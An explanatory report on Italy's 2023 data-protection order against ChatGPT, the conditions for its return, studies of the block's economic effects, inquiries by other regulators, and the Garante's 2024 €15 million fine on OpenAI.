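# Italy's 2023 ChatGPT ban and the €15 million fine on OpenAI

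## Why did Italy stop ChatGPT in March 2023, and what brought it back?

On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI, the American developer of the chatbot ChatGPT, to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in the country until 28 April. Italy was the first Western country to act against an AI chatbot, according to iTnews Asia's *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive*. The Garante investigated for another year and a half and fined the company €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante no longer had jurisdiction over OpenAI, without ruling on whether OpenAI had broken the law.

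### The rules that applied

The Garante is independent of the Italian government and has a four-member board. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law that has governed the use of personal data since 2018. Under the GDPR, "processing" means almost anything a company does with information about an identifiable person, from collecting it to deleting it.

A company needs a legal basis before it processes personal data, which means that at least one of the six grounds in Article 6 must apply. Three are relevant here. The person may have consented, or the processing may be necessary to perform a contract with that person, as when a shop needs an address to deliver a parcel. The third ground is legitimate interest, which allows processing without consent as long as people's rights do not outweigh the company's interest. A company relying on consent must ask first, while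 one relying on legitimate interest can start without asking, though people have a right to object. A company that trains a language model on text from the open web has no easy way to ask everyone the text mentions for consent.

Each EU country has its own data protection authority. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company established in the EU answers for cross-border processing mainly to its lead authority, which is the one in the country of its main or only EU establishment. In March 2023 OpenAI had no EU establishment and was still setting up an Irish company. It had named a representative in the European Economic Area, as the Garante noted in a statement carried by AGI's *"Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT*, but a representative does not count as an establishment. OpenAI therefore had no lead authority, and every national authority could act against it on its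 own territory.

### The incident of 20 March

The Garante's inquiry began with a software bug, which OpenAI's *March 20 ChatGPT outage* describes. OpenAI's servers kept user information in a cache and fetched it through an open-source library, redis-py. The servers shared a pool of connections to the cache, and each connection had one queue for requests and another for answers. If a server cancelled a request after sending it but before collecting the answer, the answer stayed in the queue, and the next request on that connection, possibly from a different user, received it. This usually caused an error, but sometimes the leftover answer was the type of data the second request was for, and a user saw somebody else's data. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI introduced a change that sharply increased the number of cancelled requests.

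Some users saw the titles of a stranger's conversations in their own chat history, and possibly the first message of a new conversation. For nine hours, until 10 a.m., the bug may also have exposed the personal details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active in that window. These details included names, email addresses, payment addresses, card types, the last four digits of card numbers and card expiry dates, but not full card numbers. Another subscriber could see them only by opening a misdirected confirmation email or visiting the subscription page at the wrong moment, and OpenAI believed that the number of people actually affected was extremely low. It could not rule out a few earlier cases. The company wrote to everyone potentially involved, including 440 people in Italy, according to the Garante's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the text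 of its decision.

This was a small leak, and OpenAI fixed the bug on the day it found it. Press reports about it nevertheless led the Garante to open an inquiry on its own initiative, and the inquiry quickly moved on to how ChatGPT worked in general. (Whether OpenAI had reported the leak to the right authority became a separate charge later.)

### The order of 30 March

The short March 2023 order, measure no. 112, does not mention the leak. It gives four grounds, according to Diffchecker's copy of the *Provvedimento del 30 marzo 2023*, which sets two machine translations side by side.

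**Information.** The Garante found that OpenAI gave no information about its processing either to users or to the other people whose data it had collected. This was too strong for users, since OpenAI had a privacy policy, last updated on 14 March, which critics of the order pointed to. The jurist Azzollini (2023), in *Qual è la vera posta in gioco su privacy e intelligenza artificiale*, replied that the policy lacked essential elements. The finding was much better supported for non-users, people who had never used ChatGPT but whose data were in the text used to train its models. The policy covered only data collected from people using OpenAI's services, so non-users could learn nothing from it.

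The Garante believed that OpenAI had no suitable legal basis for collecting personal data and using it to train its algorithms. This was its main objection. In a statement carried by the news agency AGI, it complained "above all" about the lack of justification for collecting and keeping personal data on a massive scale.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and ChatGPT sometimes made false statements about people. Some critics objected that search engines also return false information, but Azzollini found the comparison weak for two reasons. Search engines show their sources and let users judge them, whereas ChatGPT gives answers whose sources are lost in training. Search engines can also correct or remove an individual entry on request, which ChatGPT apparently could not do. Her second point is stronger because it concerns a right that the GDPR gives each person, and teaching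 users to distrust a chatbot doesn't help someone it has made a false statement about.

OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but the company did not verify their ages. The Garante held that this exposed younger children to answers unsuited to their development.

The Garante concluded that these faults together infringed five articles of the GDPR. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists what the articles cover: the general principles of processing (Article 5), lawfulness (6), children's consent (8), the information a company must give people when it collects their data (13), and data protection by design and by default (25).

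The Garante imposed a temporary limit on processing under Article 58(2)(f) GDPR. The limit took effect as soon as OpenAI received the order and covered the personal data of everyone established in Italy. The Garante gave the missing age check as one reason for this scope, since without one OpenAI could not treat children's data separately from adults'. OpenAI had 20 days to report what it had done to comply and to offer any justification for the infringements. Defying the limit could bring criminal penalties as well as a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the Garante's statement.

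OpenAI itself closed ChatGPT to Italian users, on Friday 31 March according to Reuters' *Italian minister says country's ban on ChatGPT is excessive* (2023). In its order, the Garante did not tell OpenAI to do this. The press and politicians called it a ban from the start, and the Garante's own announcement gave a similar impression by promising a halt until ChatGPT complied with privacy law.

Azzollini argued that OpenAI could legally have complied without blocking Italy, by keeping the service running and leaving out the data that the Garante had named. She suspected that this was impossible in practice because OpenAI could not isolate particular people's data in its system. If so, she added, OpenAI would also be unable to honour an individual's request to correct, erase or restrict data, which would itself breach the GDPR. An Italian lawyer who criticised the order in an online discussion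 on 2 April pointed to the same technical difficulty but blamed the Garante. He wrote that the order did not specify which data or operations it covered, and that he could not see how anyone would find and freeze the data of people living in Italy inside, for example, the archives of American newspapers. In his view, blocking access from Italy was the only way to obey without switching ChatGPT off worldwide.

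Azzollini has the stronger legal argument, since a company cannot escape a duty by building a system that makes the duty impossible to perform. But the critic was right that the order was a poor fit for the technology. Blocking Italian visitors stopped OpenAI from gathering new data from them, but it did not remove what the models had already absorbed about people in Italy, and users in other countries could still ask about those people. Read strictly, the limit covered that as well, but the Garante did not raise the point when it returned to the case in April.

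### The objections

The same lawyer criticized how the Garante had adopted the order, which its president, Pasquale Stanzione, signed alone. An internal rule allows this when a matter is too urgent to wait for the board to meet, but the measure lapses unless the board ratifies it at its first available meeting, within 30 days. Stanzione stated in the order that these conditions were met but did not explain why. OpenAI had fixed the bug behind the 20 March leak, the most obvious reason for urgency, ten days before the order, and the four grounds concerned practices that dated back at least to ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

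The board ratified the order on 8 April, which settled its formal validity but did not supply the missing reasons. According to AGI's *ChatGPT, il Garante inizia l'esame delle proposte di OpenAi* (2023), the board met in extraordinary session the same day to examine OpenAI's first proposals. It had also held a video conference with OpenAI's management on 5 April, less than a week after the order, so it is fair to question whether it was really unable to meet before the president signed.

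Matteo Salvini, deputy prime minister and leader of the League party, called the decision disproportionate. He urged people not to be hypocrites, since privacy problems "affect practically all online services" (quoted in Wanted in Rome). This is a weak legal argument, because an infringement does not become lawful by being common. Azzollini replied that an administrative authority must apply the law, so it has to protect people's rights first and can open a dialogue with the company afterwards. Italy also had few other rules to apply. Il Foglio (2023) observed that the Garante had reminded the public that some AI regulation already existed, at a time when EU lawmakers were still divided over how strictly to treat chatbots in their draft AI law.

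Stanzione presented the Garante's annual report to parliament on 6 July. In his speech, *Il potere dell'innovazione e la solitudine digitale* (Stanzione, 2023), he said that dialogue with the authority could steer innovation in a direction compatible with people's rights rather than block it. The changes that OpenAI made in April support his claim about steering. OpenAI offered to meet the Garante on 3 April, the Monday after it had closed the service, which suggests that the pressure of the emergency order worked, but there is no way to know whether an ordinary letter with a deadline would have achieved the same changes.

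Other lawyers would have preferred a European response. *The lessons learned from Italy's ban of ChatGPT* (Pollicino and De Gregorio, 2023) named the lack of European coordination as one of three questions raised by the case, along with the effectiveness and proportionality of the measure and the protection of children. The Garante had sound legal grounds for acting alone, because OpenAI had no lead authority for it to defer to. But that did not make acting alone wise, since ChatGPT worked the same way in every EU country and OpenAI had no assurance that other authorities would make the same demands. The national authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT within two weeks, and Stanzione credited the Italian order with prompting it.

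### The nine conditions

After the video conference, OpenAI sent the Garante two letters, on 6 and 7 April, offering to cooperate and asking it to revoke the limit. The Garante did not revoke it, but in measure no. 114 of 11 April (the April 2023 order) it set nine conditions and promised to suspend the limit once OpenAI had met the first seven. In the order (*Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023*, 2023), the Garante also left the investigation open and reserved the right to intervene again. The table keeps the conditions' original numbers, and its last column gives what OpenAI reported to the Garante on 28 April, according to the 2024 decision.

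| Subject | What OpenAI had to do | Deadline | What OpenAI reported on 28 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | (1) Publish a notice, for users and non-users, on how it processes data for training, the logic behind it and people's rights | 30 April | It had published a notice on training in its privacy policy and help centre |
| Information | (4) Let new users read the notice before signing up, and show it to existing users at their first login | 30 April | It had put links on the home, login and sign-up pages, and a pop-up window for existing users |
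| Right to object | (2) Give people, including non-users, a tool to object to the use of data that OpenAI obtained from third parties | 30 April | It offered an online form and a dedicated email address |
| Right to object | (6) Give users a tool to object to training on data from their use of ChatGPT, if OpenAI chose legitimate interest | 30 April | It offered an opt-out form |
| Right to correct | (3) Give people, including non-users, a tool to have false data about them corrected or, where that is technically impossible, erased | 30 April | It was still researching correction; people could send requests by the same form or by email |
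| Legal basis | (5) Stop relying on contract for training on users' data, and choose consent or legitimate interest | 30 April | It had chosen legitimate interest |
| Age | (7) Add an age gate that shuts out under-18s on the basis of the age they state | 30 April | It asked new users for a date of birth and refused under-13s; those aged 13 to 17 had to confirm a parent's consent |
| Age | (8) Submit a plan for real age verification, to exclude under-13s and also under-18s without parental consent | Plan by 31 May, in use from 30 September | Not yet due |
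| Publicity | (9) Run an information campaign on radio, television, newspapers and the internet, with content agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Not yet due |

The order does not explain why the last two conditions did not hold up ChatGPT's return. Orlando and Imbruglia (2023), in *Diritto e nuove tecnologie*, a review of legal developments, say this was because OpenAI could meet the first seven by the end of April, but age verification and a national campaign needed longer.

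The Garante ruled out contract as a legal basis for training and let OpenAI choose between consent and legitimate interest. Contract was a poor fit because a chatbot can answer a user's question without later training on the conversation. In allowing legitimate interest, the Garante was more lenient than some of its own defenders. Azzollini had argued a week earlier that OpenAI could not rely on it, because a system that gives out false data harms the people concerned. Her test was stricter than the GDPR's, which requires a balance between the company's interest and people's rights but does not require that no harm occur.

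In its press release of 12 April, *ChatGPT* (2023), the Garante kept its power to check whichever legal basis OpenAI chose, rather than approving the choice in advance. Condition 5 covered only users' data. For the text OpenAI had collected from the web, which raised the problem of non-users' data, the April 2023 order gave people a way to object but prescribed no legal basis. OpenAI went further than the condition required and declared legitimate interest as its basis for training in general.

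OpenAI conceded most on correction. A language model generates text by predicting what comes next rather than looking a person up in a file, so there is no single entry an engineer could amend to correct a false statement about someone. OpenAI told the Garante that it was still studying the problem. According to the Garante's public statement of 28 April, which Orlando and Imbruglia summarise, the company went further and said it was technically unable, for the time being, to correct errors. It offered erasure instead, which Condition 3 allowed, so the admission did not prevent ChatGPT's return. But the accuracy problem identified in the March order remained largely unsolved, and people had to find false statements about themselves and ask OpenAI to remove them.

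The age gate did not meet the wording of condition 7, which called for excluding everyone under 18. OpenAI admitted users aged 13 to 17 if they confirmed that a parent agreed, which was closer to what condition 8 described for the later system. Existing users only had to click a button stating that they were adults, or that they were over 13 and had a parent's consent. A child could still get in by entering a false date of birth. The Garante accepted the age gate for the time being.

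In other respects, OpenAI did more than the Garante had asked. The Garante had required objection and correction tools at least for people connecting from Italy. OpenAI opened its objection form to people across Europe, including non-users, and also made some of the new information available outside Europe, according to ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023).

OpenAI restored ChatGPT in Italy on 28 April, two days before the deadline and four weeks after withdrawing it. The Garante welcomed the "steps forward" and said that its investigation would continue. In law, the Garante had only suspended its limit, although headlines reported the end of a ban and Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* described the ban as withdrawn. OpenAI still had to deliver the age verification system and the information campaign, and the two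 sides were disputing the campaign before the end of May.

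## What did the ban do to users, and how did other regulators respond?

OpenAI blocked Italian internet addresses for four weeks, while people in neighbouring countries could still use ChatGPT. Economists treated this as a natural experiment. Nobody in Italy had expected the block, so it was a likely cause of any change that occurred there but not in similar countries. The economists' usual method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in the comparison countries from the change in Italy. Because OpenAI blocked only one country, this method can't separate the effects of the block from those of anything else peculiar to Italy in April 2023.

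### Programmers

Much of this research uses GitHub, a website where programmers store code and work on it together. GitHub logs every public action and when it happened.

*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), released while the block was still in force, compared 1,786 GitHub users in Italy with 6,407 in Austria and France. It reported that the output of Italian developers fell by around 50% in the first two business days. That figure covers only releases (finished versions of a program that a developer publishes for download) by users who listed a company or other organisation on their profile. On an average day about 2.4% of those users published a release, and the block lowered that share by 1.2 percentage points. The fall disappeared over the next three business days. Three broader measures of activity showed no significant change,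 and users without a listed affiliation showed no effect.

A year later, the same two economists replaced that paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), which used more than 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison group and looked at four working days on each side of the block. They found no significant overall effect on whether a user did productive work on a given day, though Italians closed fewer "issues" (reported bugs and requests). Among less experienced users, those who had opened their accounts in 2017 or later, the chance of productive work on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from a base of 23%. Project owners also accepted more of the changes these users proposed, and the statistical evidence for this is stronger than for the rise in productive work. The economists suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners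 faulty code whose errors they could not spot. They concede that it may instead have been a distraction, and they had no data on who was using it.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal for sixteen weeks, from eight weeks before the block to four weeks after it, and matched Italian users with similar foreign ones. Productivity, measured by new projects, code changes and proposals to merge code, fell by 6.4% during the block. It fell by 15.2% among novices, the quarter of users with the newest accounts, and did not change significantly among more experienced users.

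They also credit ChatGPT with a 9.6% increase in knowledge sharing, such as reviewing other people's code. This is doubtful, because knowledge sharing did not fall significantly when Italians lost ChatGPT, but rose above its earlier level after they got it back. In the week-by-week estimates, only the third week after the return shows a clear increase. If access to ChatGPT caused the increase, knowledge sharing should have been just as high before the block.

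Bonabi and colleagues say their results differ from the earlier work because that work covered a short period. That can't be the whole explanation, since they also estimate a fall of about 8% in the first week of the block. The two teams also counted different things and defined beginners differently. Bonabi and colleagues' figure is the better estimate of the overall effect because it comes from a larger sample and a longer period. But the two teams' results for beginners point in opposite directions, and neither team observed how individual programmers used the chatbot.

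### Investors and financial analysts

In *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues (2023) ranked Italian listed firms by how much of their work ChatGPT could do or assist with, and compared them with European firms of similar size, profitability and industry. The more exposed Italian firms underperformed the less exposed ones by around 9% during the block. The Italian market as a whole did not change significantly.

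Losing access to a four-month-old chatbot for a month could hardly have cut a firm's value by 9% through lost work, so if the block caused the fall, investors must have been worried about what regulators would do next. The authors give a similar explanation for why share prices did not recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned. But the lack of recovery is also consistent with something other than the block depressing those shares. A test using earlier bad news about Italy's credit rating makes general country risk a less likely cause, but it cannot rule out every other cause.

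Their evidence on financial analysts is more convincing. In *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), the same team compared analysts in Italy with foreign analysts covering the same Italian firm, so both groups had the same company news. The analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts during the block, and the drop was larger among those whose earlier reports looked more like AI-assisted writing. Forecasts also became less accurate. Bid–ask spreads (the gaps between the prices at which investors can buy and sell a share) widened, which usually means traders are less sure what the share is worth.

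### Getting round the block

Anyone in Italy could evade the block with a virtual private network (VPN), which makes a connection appear to come from another country. On Monday 3 April, the first working day without ChatGPT, Google searches about VPNs in Italy were 52 points higher on a 100-point index than Kreitmeir and Raschky estimated from other EU countries. The average difference over the whole week was about 21 points. Use of Tor, a network that hides where its users are, rose by about 9% among people connecting through unlisted entry points, which are harder for websites to recognise. Ordinary Tor use hardly changed. People who searched for VPNs did not necessarily use one, and neither the search data nor the Tor data measures how many people got back into ChatGPT.

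Evasion of the block makes all the estimates harder to interpret. If many Italians kept using ChatGPT, the studies understate the effect of losing it. But searching for a workaround also takes time, which is how Kreitmeir and Raschky initially explained the brief fall in releases. In that case, part of the measured loss reflects time spent getting around the block rather than ChatGPT's usefulness. Bonabi and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by re-running their analysis on the first week alone, when they thought few people would have had a VPN, but the search data suggest that interest in VPNs jumped that week.

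Another difficulty is that Italians could still use some other AI tools. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) wrote that Google's Bard and Anthropic's Claude remained available. Bonabi and colleagues replied that neither had launched in Europe, and they are right about Bard, which arrived there only in July. But their list of rivals omits Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 and remained available in Italy. GitHub Copilot, a paid coding assistant, also kept working. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported (5.2%) and those it did not (8.5%). A smaller loss in the supported languages is what one would expect if some people had switched to Copilot, but the difference is too small to rule out chance.

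The studies show that by spring 2023 some Italians already used ChatGPT enough that losing it had a visible effect on their work. But they can't be used to estimate what the block cost the Italian economy, because GitHub's public projects are a small and unusual part of the country's work, and four weeks is too short for firms to reorganise around a missing tool. None of the researchers tried to measure what people gained in privacy, so their results don't show whether the Garante's order was proportionate.

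### Inquiries abroad

No other country blocked ChatGPT in response to the Italian order. ChatGPT was already unavailable in China, Russia and North Korea for reasons unrelated to the GDPR. Germany's federal data protection commissioner said in early April that Germany could in principle impose a similar block, and several German state authorities then sent OpenAI questions instead. France's authority began examining complaints about ChatGPT the same month, and Spain's opened a preliminary investigation on 13 April. Several European inquiries were still open in 2024, according to *AI, ChatGPT and the EDPB*, a briefing by the law firm William Fry.

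In June 2023, Japan's regulator warned OpenAI not to collect sensitive data without people's consent and told it to explain in Japanese what it used personal data for, but did not find a breach of the law. The 20 March leak had affected 687 users in South Korea. In July 2023, the country's regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours, but did not penalise the company for the bug.

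Canada's investigation took the longest and examined in the most depth how OpenAI trained its models. The federal privacy commissioner announced it on 4 April 2023, according to the Ontario Bar Association's *AI Innovation Meets Privacy Regulation*, and the privacy authorities of Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta joined it. They published their findings on 6 May 2026 in the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026).

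The four authorities accepted that developing ChatGPT was an appropriate purpose. But they found that OpenAI had collected far more personal data than it needed to train GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models ChatGPT used when the investigation began. More than 99% of the data for the initial stage of training came from publicly accessible websites, including social media and discussion forums, where people write about their health and politics or spread rumours about others.

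OpenAI argued that it had implied consent to use this material. The federal, British Columbia and Alberta authorities rejected the argument because some of the data were sensitive and because people who had posted online before ChatGPT existed could not reasonably have expected a company to train a model on their posts. They reached the same conclusion about users' conversations. Quebec, under its own law, faulted OpenAI for not documenting how it had informed people or obtained consent where consent was required.

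The authorities then disagreed about whether OpenAI had fixed the problems. The federal office considered the matter conditionally resolved because OpenAI had retired both models, introduced a filter that masks names, phone numbers and other personal details before training, and promised clearer notices and quarterly progress reports. British Columbia and Alberta concluded that their stricter statutes did not allow them to do the same, because OpenAI had not obtained consent for the scraped data and could not obtain it. Quebec also left the consent issue unresolved. OpenAI disagreed with most of the findings, and the investigation ended in commitments rather than a fine.

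One of the federal office's reasons is somewhat questionable. The office noted that people's reasonable expectations have changed because the public now knows more about how companies train AI. That is true, but accepting it as a reason rewards a company for doing something without permission until everyone has heard of it. The filter is a better reason because it reduces the amount of personal data that goes into a model, whatever people expect.

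The Canadian result does not apply directly to Europe because Canadian law normally requires consent to use personal data, whereas OpenAI could invoke legitimate interest under the GDPR.

### The European taskforce

On 13 April 2023 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national authorities agree on common readings of the GDPR, discussed the Italian order and set up a ChatGPT taskforce. The taskforce was to "foster cooperation and to exchange information" on possible enforcement, according to the announcement quoted in Advanced Television's *EDPB ChatGPT taskforce* (2023). The EDPB's *Report of the work undertaken by the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) lists the more specific tasks the board set in January 2024: exchanging information about OpenAI, coordinating what authorities told the public, and identifying issues that needed a common approach.

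The taskforce could not fine OpenAI, order it to change anything or overrule a national authority. The EDPB itself can issue binding decisions. On the day it announced the taskforce, it also announced a binding decision on Meta's transfers of Facebook data to the United States (EDPB, 2023). In that case Ireland, as Meta's lead authority, had drafted a decision and other authorities had objected to it. OpenAI had no lead authority in 2023, so there was no draft decision for other authorities to object to.

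The taskforce's report, which the EDPB published in May 2024, gave only "preliminary views" on investigations covering the period up to February 2024. PONT Data&Privacy's *EDPB report on the work of the ChatGPT Taskforce* (2024) notes that these views did not prejudge any national authority's own analysis. Verdict reported that OpenAI's web scraping, its automated collection of text from websites, still did not comply with EU law, but the taskforce had not reached that conclusion.

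The taskforce did not rule out OpenAI relying on legitimate interest for scraping, but the interest had to be real, the data had to be necessary to pursue it, and the interest had to be balanced against people's rights. Safeguards can tip that balance in the company's favour. William Fry lists the taskforce's examples, which include setting precise criteria for what to collect, excluding sources such as public social media profiles, and deleting or anonymising personal data before training. The taskforce accepted that nobody could examine every item in so large a collection, but put the burden on OpenAI to prove that its safeguards worked. The Canadian authorities later took a fairly similar position on filtering, even though they started from consent.

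According to the taskforce, the GDPR's fairness principle prevents a company from passing its duties on to its users. OpenAI could not avoid responsibility by saying in its terms that users were responsible for the personal data they typed into ChatGPT. If it wanted to train on their conversations, it had to tell them.

The taskforce was more flexible about people whose data OpenAI had scraped. The GDPR exempts companies from notifying people individually where this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort, and the taskforce thought OpenAI might qualify. A company that uses this exemption must still protect people's rights, for example by making the information public. The Garante had set much the same requirement as its first condition for ChatGPT's return.

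On accuracy, the taskforce accepted that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to produce likely text rather than to give accurate information, but observed that users tend to take its answers about other people as fact. It wanted OpenAI to warn users that answers may be biased or invented. However, it said such warnings "are not sufficient to comply with the data accuracy principle", as quoted in ITPro's *ChatGPT answers still can’t be trusted as EU regulators cite GDPR non-compliance*. It did not say what would be sufficient, so companies had no agreed way to meet the requirement.

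The taskforce said that people must be able to exercise their data protection rights easily and that OpenAI should keep improving its tools for this. It noted that OpenAI steered people towards erasure when it could not correct an answer, as it had done in Italy. Two years later, OpenAI told the Canadian authorities that it still could not make a trained model unlearn a particular person's data. Instead, if it could verify that the data belonged to the person asking, it blocked the data from its answers and filtered it out of future training.

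### Legitimate interest after the taskforce

The Irish Data Protection Commission asked the EDPB for a fuller answer, and the EDPB adopted Opinion 28/2024 on 17 December 2024, three days before the Garante announced its fine. The EDPB confirmed that a company may rely on legitimate interest to develop and use an AI model, but only if it passes the three-part test in the particular case. The balance depends partly on what people could reasonably expect, and posting something publicly does not settle it. A company is more likely to pass if it masks personal data or lets people object before training begins.

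The EDPB also said that if a company trains a model unlawfully, later use of the model can be unlawful too, depending on the circumstances. Another company that adopts the model should check how its developer trained it. If the chance of anyone extracting personal data from the model is insignificant, the model is anonymous and the GDPR no longer applies to its operation. The EDPB left authorities to assess anonymity model by model.

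On 19 November 2025, the European Commission proposed to write part of this into the GDPR through a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. A new Article 88c would state that companies may rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, unless another law expressly requires consent or people's rights outweigh the company's interest. It would also require safeguards, including an unconditional right to object. A separate amendment would create a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite a company's efforts to keep them out.

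On 11 February 2026, the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a joint opinion on the package. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, must both adopt the amendments before they can take effect. Article 88c would keep the balancing test, so a company would still have to show that its training respected people's rights.

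## What did the 2024 decision find, and how did it reach €15 million?

The Garante charged OpenAI on 26 January 2024 over its practices up to 30 March 2023, the date of the emergency order. OpenAI replied in writing in March 2024 and at a hearing in April. In its decision of 2 November, the Garante found five infringements and fined the company, but left open whether legitimate interest can justify training a language model. The fine was the first for generative AI under the GDPR, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024).

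OpenAI's broadest defence was that the GDPR began to apply to it only once people in the EU had discovered ChatGPT and started using it as a service. The company had released the chatbot on 30 November 2022 as a free "research preview". The Garante replied that the GDPR's application depended on the company's intention to offer a service, which it inferred from the release of a free, easy-to-use product to the whole world. The inference is somewhat weak, since the interface was only in English and OpenAI said it had not targeted Italy. But the defence could have delayed the GDPR's application by only about two months, because OpenAI began selling ChatGPT Plus on 1 February 2023 and had hundreds of subscribers in Italy by March.

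### An incident reported to the wrong authority

Article 33 GDPR gives a company 72 hours to report a personal data breach to the competent authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. OpenAI reported the leak of 20 March 2023 within the deadline, on 23 March, but to the Irish DPC. The report included the number of people potentially affected in each EU country. OpenAI assumed that the Irish DPC would inform the other authorities, and explained that it had been about to open an Irish subsidiary.

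The Garante answered that an establishment must be a real and lasting operation. The Irish company did not exist even on paper until 24 March, according to the dates OpenAI gave the Court of Rome (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). OpenAI therefore owed a report to every authority whose residents the leak might have affected. This is legally correct, but the mistake did little harm, because OpenAI had hidden nothing and wrote to the users itself. The Garante rated the infringement as minor.

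### No proof of a legal basis at launch

A company must choose a legal basis before it starts processing personal data, and Article 5(2) GDPR requires it to be able to prove that it complied. OpenAI gave the Garante two documents. The first was an impact assessment, which examines the risks to people's data, and its first draft was dated 24 February 2023. The second was an undated legitimate interest assessment. OpenAI had begun work on it on 11 January, six weeks after ChatGPT's launch, and later said that it had finished the first draft on 24 February too.

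OpenAI maintained that it had always relied on legitimate interest for training and on contract for providing the service. It pointed to its privacy policy of 14 March 2023, which mentioned its legitimate interests in developing its services. The Garante found that the policy came too late and was too vague, since it did not specify which interests OpenAI was pursuing. People can hardly use their right to object to processing they don't know about.

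In its decision, the Garante held only that OpenAI could not prove it had identified an adequate legal basis for training ChatGPT before launch. Some reports suggested a broader finding. ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations*, for example, quoted the authority as finding that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT "without having an adequate legal basis". *Italian DPA Fines OpenAI for GDPR Non-Compliance* (Chiara, 2025) makes the same distinction. A company that had documented its assessment before launch might have escaped this finding while training on the same data. There is a good reason to require the assessment before launch, since a company that writes it afterward has a strong incentive to justify what it has already done.

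### What people could find out

On 30 March 2023 OpenAI's privacy policy was available only in English, and new users could not read it before entering their details. It gave non-users no information about training. Users could read that OpenAI might use their data to improve its services and conduct research, but the Garante did not think people would understand this to mean training an AI model. The Garante found that OpenAI had breached its duties to inform people (Articles 12 and 13) and the general principle of transparency (Article 5).

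OpenAI answered that it had published more than 170 posts, papers and articles about its work since 2016. It added that a pop-up had told users since launch that OpenAI's trainers might review their conversations to improve its systems. The Garante accepted that such notices could supplement a privacy policy but not replace it. It saw no reason why ordinary people, least of all non-users, would look for OpenAI's research papers. It also found the argument hard to reconcile with OpenAI's claim that it had not expected ChatGPT to become so popular, since the public was unlikely to be reading a specialised research company's papers.

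The facts about non-users are hard to dispute, but the Garante's use of Article 13 is open to question. That article covers data that a company collects from the person concerned. Data from other sources, such as web pages, fall under Article 14, which has an exemption for disproportionate effort. The EDPB taskforce thought OpenAI might qualify for this exemption, and OpenAI cited it in its appeal. The Garante did not find a breach of Article 14. The exemption might not have been enough, because OpenAI would still have had to argue that its research papers adequately informed the public.

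### Age checks and Yoti

OpenAI's terms set a minimum age of 13 and required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, but the company checked neither. It argued that neither the GDPR nor Italian law requires age verification, that it did not aim ChatGPT at children, and that its filters protected users of all ages. It also argued that Article 8 of the GDPR, which covers children's consent, applies only when a company relies on consent.

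The Garante accepted the argument about Article 8 and dropped that charge, but it used OpenAI's reliance on contract against the company. OpenAI had to be able to show that its contracts with users were valid, and under its own terms a teenager's contract required a parent's permission. Without any check, OpenAI could not show this. The Garante concluded that the company had failed to take suitable measures to comply with the GDPR (Article 24) and to build data protection into the service (Article 25). It rejected the lack of a common European standard for age checks as an excuse.

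This reasoning is fairly strong because it relies on OpenAI's own terms, not on a general duty to verify ages. But it is mainly about contracts, whereas the Garante (2024) stressed in its press release of 20 December the risk of ChatGPT giving children under 13 unsuitable answers.

By the time of the decision, OpenAI had introduced real age verification in Italy. In May 2023 it had sent the Garante a list of options, including Italy's public digital identity system, and the Garante told it to choose for itself. In September OpenAI picked Yoti, a company that specialises in age checks. After a short trial, it offered users three methods:

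- **Selfie:** Yoti estimates the user's age from a photo, which it then deletes. OpenAI gave the error as 1.79 years.
- **Identity document:** Yoti scans a passport, driving licence or identity card and calculates the age from the date of birth.
- **Credit card:** Yoti requests authorisation for a temporary payment of £0.30 on a card in the user's name.

Yoti sends OpenAI only a session number and the result, so OpenAI does not receive the photo or the document. An error of 1.79 years is large enough for some 12-year-olds to pass as 13. The Garante did not assess whether the system was good enough.

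### The campaign of May 2023

The April 2023 order gave OpenAI until 15 May to run an information campaign. On the day of the deadline, OpenAI reported that it had complied. *La Repubblica* had published an interview with OpenAI's chief technology officer, Mira Murati, and OpenAI had bought space for educational notices in that newspaper and in *La Stampa*. It had also put up a web page and proposed making a video with the Garante.

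Three days later, the Garante objected strongly that OpenAI had not agreed any of this with it first. It gave the company one day to submit a new plan, then extended the deadline to 23 May. OpenAI offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations, that it lacked the information to judge the proposed social media activity, and that OpenAI could not use the Garante's logo.

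OpenAI described the episode as a misunderstanding. It had less than five weeks and no marketing department or communications office in Europe, and it thought the order already made the campaign's main content clear. It offered to run another campaign. The Garante held that OpenAI had disobeyed an order, because it had not sought agreement and because such a short campaign could not reach the general public. Non-users were the main concern because they had no other way to learn that OpenAI might hold their data.

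The infringement is clear from the wording of the order, which required both prior agreement and broadcasting. Its seriousness is more debatable, because OpenAI ran something on time and offered to do more within days of the Garante's objection.

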